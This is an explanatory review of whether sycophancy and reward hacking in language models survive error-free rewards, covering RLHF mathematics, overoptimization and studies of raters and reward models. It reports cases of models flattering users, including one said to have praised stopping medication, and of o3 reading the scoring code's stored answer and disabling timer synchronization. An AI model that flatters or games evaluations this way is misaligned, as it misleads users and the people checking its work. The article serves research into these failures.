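# Whether sycophancy and gaming persist when rater and reward-model errors are removed

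## What removing the errors means

Developers train language models such as ChatGPT partly on feedback. People or automatic checks score the model's responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Models trained this way sometimes flatter their users or get a high score on a task without doing it. The obvious explanation is that the scores were wrong, because a person or test code gave credit to responses that didn't deserve it. Researchers disagree about whether such errors fully explain both behaviors. If they do, accurate scoring would end both.

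*Sycophancy* is endorsing a user's stated or implied view, or praising the user, where accuracy calls for correction. A well-known case followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which the company began withdrawing three days later. Gerken's BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reported a Reddit user's claim that the chatbot had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication, telling them "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Only the user's own account supports this exchange, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged more generally that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

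*Gaming* is getting, or trying to get, a high score by means that the task-setter did not intend. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3's program searched through the scoring code as it ran, found that answer and returned it. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether such a plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

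### From a rater's choice to a model's behavior

Before feedback training, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, and usually learns to imitate example answers too. The result is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Feedback training shifts these probabilities.

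In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *rater* typically reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters disagree with each other and with themselves, so the standard mathematics, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out in full, treats the choice as a matter of probability. Each response has a reward $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

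$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins about 73% of the time. Developers fit a *reward model*, usually a second neural network, to a large set of such comparisons. It can then score responses that no rater has read, since training requires far more scores than people could supply.

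The next step optimizes the policy against the reward model. Training looks for the policy that scores best, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The *KL divergence* in the penalty measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become, and it is measured in nats. If the policy now always gives a reply that the starting model gave one time in twenty, it has moved by $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, on that prompt. $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, and a larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase reward.

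If training finds the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

In this idealized picture, training only changes the probabilities of responses the starting model could already give, raising some and lowering others.

*Best-of-n* uses a reward model without changing the policy. It draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Like $\beta$, $n$ controls the optimization pressure, since a larger draw reaches further into the high-scoring tail. With either method, enough pressure on an imperfect reward can make the true quality of the responses fall while the score still rises, which is called overoptimization.

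Some tasks need neither raters nor a reward model because a *grader*, such as a set of tests for a program or a proof checker, can supply the reward directly. In practice, developers mix these sources. OpenAI says that it combines many reward signals and that their relative weights shape the final behavior. The April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report a test of this explanation.

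### Where the reward can be wrong

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses $r^*$ for the true objective, which is what the developers want, and $\tilde r$ for the proxy that replaces it in training. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks responses in a different order from $r^*$. Ranking errors can enter at several stages, and fixing one stage may leave errors from the others in place.

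**Random rater mistakes** happen when raters tire, misread or click the wrong button. They mostly increase the amount of data needed. Suppose nine in ten careful raters would prefer the accurate answer to an inaccurate one, and accidents reverse one choice in five. The accurate answer still wins 74% of the comparisons. Its lead in reward shrinks by about half, but with enough data it keeps the lead.

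**Systematic rater bias.** More data does not help when raters lean the same way. If six raters in ten prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, a million comparisons will only establish more firmly that flattery earns the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues accept the premise that training can absorb such a bias into the reward model and then amplify it in the policy, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shares that premise. The reward model in this example predicts the raters correctly, but the raters are wrong about $r^*$. "Removing the errors" can therefore mean making the reward model match its raters perfectly or making the raters judge correctly, and the first does not correct the raters' bias.

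A bias of this kind may not show up before training starts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an early experiment in which people judged, from a single camera angle, whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where it looked like a grasp. The raters might have judged most hand movements well enough, but training led the policy to the movements they judged badly. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual depth cues.

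**Estimation errors** arise because a reward model is trained on a finite number of comparisons and has to generalize to all other responses. Even if every comparison is right, some of its reward estimates will be too high and some too low. Optimization favors responses whose reward is overestimated. Best-of-n, for example, does this by keeping the response with the highest estimated reward.

A *loophole* is a flaw in a grader or task environment that lets a wrong solution earn full reward. Dharna and colleagues describe one in NetHack, a dungeon game, where an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The grader checked whether the Oracle's symbol stood next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters on the screen then changed appearance at every step, until one looked like the Oracle and passed the check.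 Fixing a loophole means changing either the reward function or the environment, depending on which contains the flaw, though Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

Sycophancy and gaming can also arise when the reward contains no error at all. If every user who states an opinion in the training set happens to be right, the rater correctly rewards the model for agreeing. The rules "say what is true" and "agree with the user" then earn the same rewards, and a model that has learned the second will also agree with users who are wrong. Similarly, if a set of tests is so thorough that only correct programs pass, "solve the problem" and "make the tests pass" earn the same rewards until the model meets a weaker set of tests. This is called *misgeneralization*, in which the model learns a rule that fits every correctly rewarded training case but differs from the intended rule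 elsewhere. A better rater would not help, since the labels are already right, but different training cases might, such as some in which the user is wrong.

### A definition that would settle the question in advance

Many writers call gaming "reward hacking", a term with two meanings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some people use it only for exploiting a reward during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation function, even after training.

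Under the narrow meaning, gaming can be ruled out by definition, without training a model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines the behavior as what happens when optimization shifts probability toward outputs that maximize $\tilde r$ while degrading $r^*$. If the proxy is correct, so that it ranks all outputs as $r^*$ does, shifting probability toward outputs with a higher $\tilde r$ also shifts it toward outputs with a higher $r^*$, and the degradation can't occur. Testing whether a model trained on perfectly labeled outcomes still cheats therefore requires a wider definition.

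Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say an action games the specification if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. That function need not be the one that supplied the training reward. METR (2026), in evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, likewise defined cheating by what the model does in the test, namely exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. That test environment plainly had a flaw, but the behavior meets METR's definition whether or not the rewards that trained the model were also flawed.

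The separation also matters for interpreting the o3 case. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its score on METR's tasks, and takes the behavior as evidence that the model had learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded. That inference is plausible, but a model that had earned all its rewards honestly could also have learned the rule "make the tests pass", which could lead to the same behavior.

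Sycophancy avoids this problem more easily because its definition compares a response with the facts and doesn't mention a reward. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the rate at which a policy agrees with users whose stated or implied belief is false. They exclude mistakes the model would make even if the user had expressed no opinion. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of specification gaming, which is reasonable if the user's approval is the score.

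The drawback of defining behavior by intention is that people must judge what somebody intended. METR faced this problem with a programming task in which the model often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere within reach and wrote code to read them, though there were none to read. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but was not sure that "cheating" was the right word. Borderline cases like this make any measured rate of gaming somewhat uncertain, but they don't make the question empty, as the narrow definition does.

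### Three possible answers

The behavior may come entirely from errors that people can find and fix. Shapira and colleagues come close to this view for the *increase* in sycophancy during RLHF. In their analysis, optimization amplifies a bias but does not create one, so the source must lie in the learned reward. If so, the remedy is better scoring, through more careful raters, more accurate reward models and graders without loopholes. This would be laborious, but developers would know what to work on and could watch the behavior decline as the scoring improved.

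Another possibility is that the behavior comes from errors, but nobody can find all of them. METR warns that gaming will be harder to tell from intended behavior as models become more capable, and that even on automatically scored tasks, it can take specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimization from a cheat. Nobody noticed the Oracle loophole until a stronger agent found it. If some errors can't be found, correcting every known error is not enough, and a fall in *detected* gaming is weak evidence of a fall in gaming. The remedy then has to include ways of judging work that raters cannot judge unaided.

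The remaining possibility is that some of the behavior persists under correct rewards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues for a related view, that training on preferences is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. Even if sycophancy starts elsewhere, it may not persist, because a correct reward could still remove a habit that it did not create. How much it removes depends partly on the pressure. If a starting model flatters half the time and a correct reward scores the frank answer higher by 1, the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 2$ still leaves flattery in 12% of responses. More pressure would reduce that share, but it would not correct a wrong rule that fits every training case, because there the reward has nothing to correct. Developers would then have to change something other than the accuracy of the scores, such as the choice of training cases or what the model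 learns before feedback begins.

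## Sycophancy and what human raters prefer

In a 2021 blog post, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. If this explains sycophancy, raters should sometimes choose a response that agrees with the user over an accurate one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for that preference in human comparisons of responses and in the reward model behind a commercial assistant.

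"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic on several kinds of task. After a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, which fits Cotra's explanation but doesn't establish it, since the models also had other kinds of training in common.

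### What raters choose

Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

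$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much feature $i$ affected the choice when the other features were equal. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

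Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so these raters leaned only slightly toward agreement.

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. The comparisons come from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing responses on an open website, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A language model graded the claims and how far each response endorsed them. In a separate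 check, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
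| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF may be warranted, since it is far larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena looks worse, because its voters favored the more agreeable response most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid, and their preference for agreement grew as the stakes for the user rose. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the moral claim was invalid. Whether and how much human raters prefer flattery therefore depends on who they are and what they were asked to judge.

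Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so the table doesn't show how sycophantic each dataset would make a model. They point out that even warranted agreement could teach a model to link agreement in general with reward, a misgeneralization from correct labels.

### What the reward model learned

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

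The gap between 95% and 45% comes partly from presentation. The researchers picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 drafts, so it was far more polished than the bare correction. The 45% figure is more informative because both responses in that comparison gave reasons. Crowdworkers usually chose explained corrections over the agreeing responses, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and had not written the prompts.

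Sharma and colleagues tested the same reward model after adding a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. They changed nothing else. In best-of-n tests with up to 32 drafts, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses with this exchange than without it. It had evidently learned something about the difference between truth and agreement that its usual scores didn't fully reflect.

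Even with the ordinary reward model, best-of-n sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often and to give more praise tailored to what the user hoped to hear. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began.

The researchers also tested an error-free reward. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses for each misconception and selected one with an "oracle" that always ranks truthful responses first. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% when the Claude 2 reward model made the selection. The oracle picks a truthful response whenever there is one, so in that 25% of cases the model had presumably not written any,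 and better ranking alone could not have helped. Because the researchers had told the model to be sycophantic, the 25% is not an estimate for ordinary assistants.

### How optimization amplifies a lean toward agreement

These results leave a puzzle, because optimizing the same reward model raised some kinds of sycophancy and lowered others. Shapira and colleagues derive the condition that separates the two cases. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. For the optimal policy at pressure $\beta$, they prove that

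$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

The left side is the change in the rate of agreement. The denominator is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that the starting model's agreeing responses have a higher average exponential weight $e^{\beta r}$ than its other responses.

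Because each response either agrees or corrects, the formula reduces to a comparison of two averages. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree, $m_1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those responses, and $m_0$ the average over the corrections. The new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

Suppose a model agrees with some false claim 30% of the time and $\beta = 1$. Every agreeing response scores 1.0 and every correction 0.5. Then $m_1 = e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$ and $m_0 = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the share of agreement after training is

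$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 \times 1.65} \approx 0.41$$

If agreement and correction score the same, the two averages cancel and the share stays at 30%. If the scores are swapped, so that correction gets 1.0, the share falls to about 21%. More pressure widens the differences, and at $\beta = 5$ the three shares are about 84%, 30% and 3%.

In the middle case, the reward is unbiased in the sense that it favors neither agreement nor correction. Training on it adds no sycophancy, but also removes none of what the model started with, however long it continues. To reduce that sycophancy, the reward has to favor correction, as an accurate reward would when the user is wrong. Removing a reward's bias toward agreement therefore doesn't necessarily make it accurate.

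Even a slight preference for agreement can make a model agree much more often when $\beta$ is large. If agreement wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, which is about the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression, it earns only 0.24 more reward. That difference raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 35% at $\beta = 1$, and to 83% at $\beta = 10$.

Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change in agreement is roughly $\beta\, p(1-p)$ times the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrections. In the first case above, this gives $0.21 \times 0.5$, or 10.5 points, close to the exact 11.4. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, agreement changes little in a model that almost always corrects the claim.

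Average scores can mislead under strong optimization pressure. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 to 0.5, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it rises from 30% to 31% of responses. At $\beta = 1$ it falls to 7%, because the few excellent corrections now make up most responses. Similarly, a few brilliantly written pieces of flattery could make agreement more common even if corrections scored higher on average. Best-of-n works in a similar way, except that it depends on a response's rank among the model's responses and not the size of its score.

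### From comparisons to the reward gap

Where does the gap come from? Comparing two agreeing responses, or two corrections, can't by itself put one group ahead of the other. Only mixed pairs can, in which a rater chooses between agreement $y_1$ and correction $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues summarize these choices in a *mixed-pair bias statistic*, which for the Bradley–Terry model is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

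$B$ is the average log-odds that raters choose agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is unlimited data, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. The gap of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to raters who choose agreement in 62% of mixed pairs. If the model describes the raters only approximately, agreement is guaranteed a higher average reward only when $B$ exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

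Averaging log-odds can give the opposite result from counting wins. Suppose raters choose an agreeing response over a correction 60% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the agreeing response is among the worst tenth. Agreement then wins 54% of these pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for most pairs and −4.60 for the rest, so they average slightly below zero. A developer who counted votes would conclude that the raters were biased toward agreement, although weak optimization on their choices would slightly reduce agreement. Because rare but nearly unanimous rejections strongly affect the average, raters who firmly reject the worst flattery may reduce sycophancy more than a vote count would indicate.

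Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The supportive responses received a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

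To test the prediction, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-$n$ with a different model supplying the responses. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. This would explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got from a single reward model, since the same reward can favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

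The test supports the theory's account of how reward affects behavior better than its account of how raters affect reward, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure the human choices behind the three reward models. A reward model may favor agreement on a prompt because its raters did, or because it misjudges the facts and scores the user's answer as correct. The researchers also acknowledge that the two instructions may have produced different styles, and that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone. Some of the prompts are odd tests of accuracy, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

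### Penalizing agreement

If the gap causes the increase, subtracting the gap should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues propose to train on a corrected reward,

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)$$

applied only to prompts in which the user's claim is false. They ask for the policy that stays closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result without agreeing more often than the starting model did. The answer is this reward with the smallest sufficient penalty, $\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$, or zero if agreement wasn't going to increase anyway. In the worked example $\lambda$ is 0.5. It brings agreement down from 1.0 to 0.5, level with correction, and the share returns to 30%.

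This penalty aims only to undo the amplification. A larger one would also remove some of the agreement that existed before it. With $\lambda = 1$, agreement in the example falls to 21%. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one $\lambda$ for all prompts.

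They did not train a model with their penalty. As evidence that the approach works, they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-n. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads agreement from a network's internal activity, can provide such a measure. The experiment changed only the reward, so its result indicates that at least some sycophancy goes away when the reward stops favoring it.

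*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, calls sycophancy "not a fixable bug" but a structural feature of training on positive preferences. Cheng argues that raters weigh accuracy, tone, detail and many other context-dependent qualities, then have to reduce that judgment to a single choice between responses. Much of the judgment is lost, but agreement is simple enough to survive, so the model learns it as a stand-in for quality. On this account, collecting more comparisons can't recover the information that each one leaves out. Cheng recommends asking raters what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better.

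The part about quantity is right when raters lean the same way, but comparisons need not produce such a lean. Community Alignment also consists of comparisons, and its preferred responses were hardly more agreeable than the alternatives. The mixed-pair statistic can be zero or negative. The truth-prompted Claude 2 reward model is also a difficulty for the argument, because it was trained largely on comparisons and still kept enough information to rank truth higher when prompted to do so. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, trained with a list of principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, however, Claude 1.3 was the model that backed down 98% of the time, and GPT-4 was the most robust to suggested wrong answers.

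A better reason for caution about penalties is that someone has to know when the user is wrong. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right, so the formula needs a list of prompts with false claims and a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues concede that agreement is often implicit, that any practical detector will be noisy, and that optimization may exploit its mistakes. People can supply the list for well-known misconceptions, but for the hardest ones it requires the same knowledge that the raters lacked, and asking them "what is wrong with this response?" wouldn't supply that knowledge either.

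Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give a different argument that sycophancy can persist. They model the policy as a learner that cannot represent approval and accuracy separately. When agreement brings approval, the learner treats the approval as evidence that it was right and keeps agreeing. They present this as a stable outcome rather than a passing error in human feedback. But their model also assumes that the feedback is imperfect or biased. It therefore shows how sycophancy could persist in a flawed learner under flawed feedback, but leaves open whether it would persist in the same learner under correct feedback.

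Shapira and colleagues suggest another remedy, replacing human preferences with written rules or supervision by other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this can go wrong. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favor sycophancy, and had a language model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each guide and on an opposite guide that played the value down.

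After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for their opposites, and the difference had the same sign for all 20 values. For randomly chosen values, the sign varied. An automatic judge can thus reintroduce the bias without any human rater. However, the opposing guides led to rates only 3 points apart, and more than a third of responses were still sycophantic under either. This suggests that much of a model's sycophancy can be fairly insensitive to moderate changes in the reward. It doesn't show that the remaining sycophancy would persist under a correct reward, because the opposite guides did not reward accuracy as such and the difference was still growing when training stopped.

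### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o lists changes to how the model used memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, along with a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

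Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of behavior looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first public explanation, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

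The update reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and to limit the damage OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Restoring the previous version then took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to revise its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

This fits the amplification theory well, since a signal that favors agreement was given more weight and agreement increased. It is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because the rollback reversed every change at once and so can't show that the thumbs signal was responsible. OpenAI said the earlier version it restored had "more balanced responses", but gave no rate of sycophancy for that version or the withdrawn one, so how much sycophancy remained after the rollback is unknown. OpenAI committed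 to adding sycophancy tests to its process for later models.

### How much sycophancy remains

Bhattacharjee and colleagues independently tested some of those later models. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, with some Claude models close to zero. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

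The lowest rate in this wide range shows that a capable commercial model can almost entirely avoid sycophancy on a demanding test. It doesn't show how the developer achieved this, since the models differ in their data, rewards and much else. The messages are also artificial and deliberately provocative, so the rates don't measure how often models flatter real users.

The same study found that sycophancy can change while the model and its training stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. OpenAI had noted that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. Raters who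 judge responses written without a profile would not see this increase.

Most of these tests concern claims that a user makes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (a different Cheng) looked instead at whether 11 models, including GPT-4o, approve of what users *do*. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had decided that all of these writers had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When users described harmful acts such as deception or forgery, the models sided with them 47% of the time.

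These figures are not comparable with the 0.18 to 47.88% range, and the models are mostly older. A Reddit verdict is also a weaker standard than a fact, because the community hears only the writer's side and may be harsh. But the models sided with the writer in half of these cases, although the community had voted against the writer in all of them, so they were not just reproducing the community's judgment.

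### A rater's error or a rater's wish

A rater who chooses agreement over correction may share the user's misconception. That choice is an error by the rater's own standards, and knowing the facts would change it. Or the rater may know that the user is wrong and still prefer the response that is kinder or saves the user embarrassment, in which case more information wouldn't change the choice. The reward model is trained only on the choice, so it learns the same thing in both cases.

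Shapira and colleagues suggest a way to study whether raters favor what they already believe. If they do, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person holds the belief. They conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic models than data from independent raters, but they haven't tested this. Chatbot Arena's strong lean toward sycophantic responses on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. However, the three datasets differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test.

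Cheng and colleagues tested how users respond to sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. Others discussed their own real conflicts with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies rated them higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right (by 25% in the live conversations) and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship (by 10%).

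This preference is hard to attribute to rater error, since it appeared in all three experiments and is consistent with how users responded to OpenAI's trial. A model that predicted these people's ratings perfectly would reward flattery, and more careful rating might not change that.

Still, the participants may not have wanted flattery for its own sake. Those in the imagined conflicts did not know that the community had judged against them. In one experiment, the sycophantic reply had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective. They seem to have valued it partly because they mistook it for an honest opinion. The experiments did not test whether they would still have preferred it after learning the verdict, or a month after failing to apologize. If they would not have, the original rating was mistaken, though only someone with knowledge the user lacked could have said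 so at the time.

If the answer is yes, then "error" can only mean a departure from what the developer wants, and the developer has to decide whether a satisfied user counts as a success. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, and in April 2025 the company withdrew a model that its trial users had liked.

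## Overoptimization of a reward model trained on error-free labels

Even if the raters' preferences are correct by definition, the reward model must still predict their preferences among responses they never saw. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much a policy gains from optimizing such predictions and when further optimization makes its responses worse.

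### A model in place of the raters

The experiment needed quality scores for so many responses that paying people to rate them would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. This *gold reward model* has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI had earlier trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers treated its score as the true quality of a response, even where a person might have disagreed.

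A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the researchers always labeled the one with the higher score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and trained *proxy reward models* of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The gold model's score defines what is good, so the labels contain no rater error and no response can win by fooling the gold model.

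Error-free labels show which response in a pair has the higher gold score, but not by how much. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 gets the same label as a pair whose scores differ by 2. If labels were instead drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the gap, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they would reflect its size over many comparisons. Gao and colleagues tried this and got noisier results.

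They then optimized the policy against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, and reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the policy in many small steps. The gold model scored the resulting responses on a scale where the starting policy averages zero, but its scores did not affect the optimization. As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

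One of the prompts was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 sampled answers, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. From 100 sampled answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Scores on a single question jump around as the number of samples grows, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

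Selecting responses with the gold model could only have raised the average gold score. The decline must therefore come from responses that the proxy and the gold model score differently, even though all of the proxy's training labels were correct.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of draws:

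$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this gives $6.91 - 1.00$, or about 5.9 nats, so $d$ is 2.4. Sixty times as many draws give only 10.0 nats and a $d$ of 3.2.

The gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

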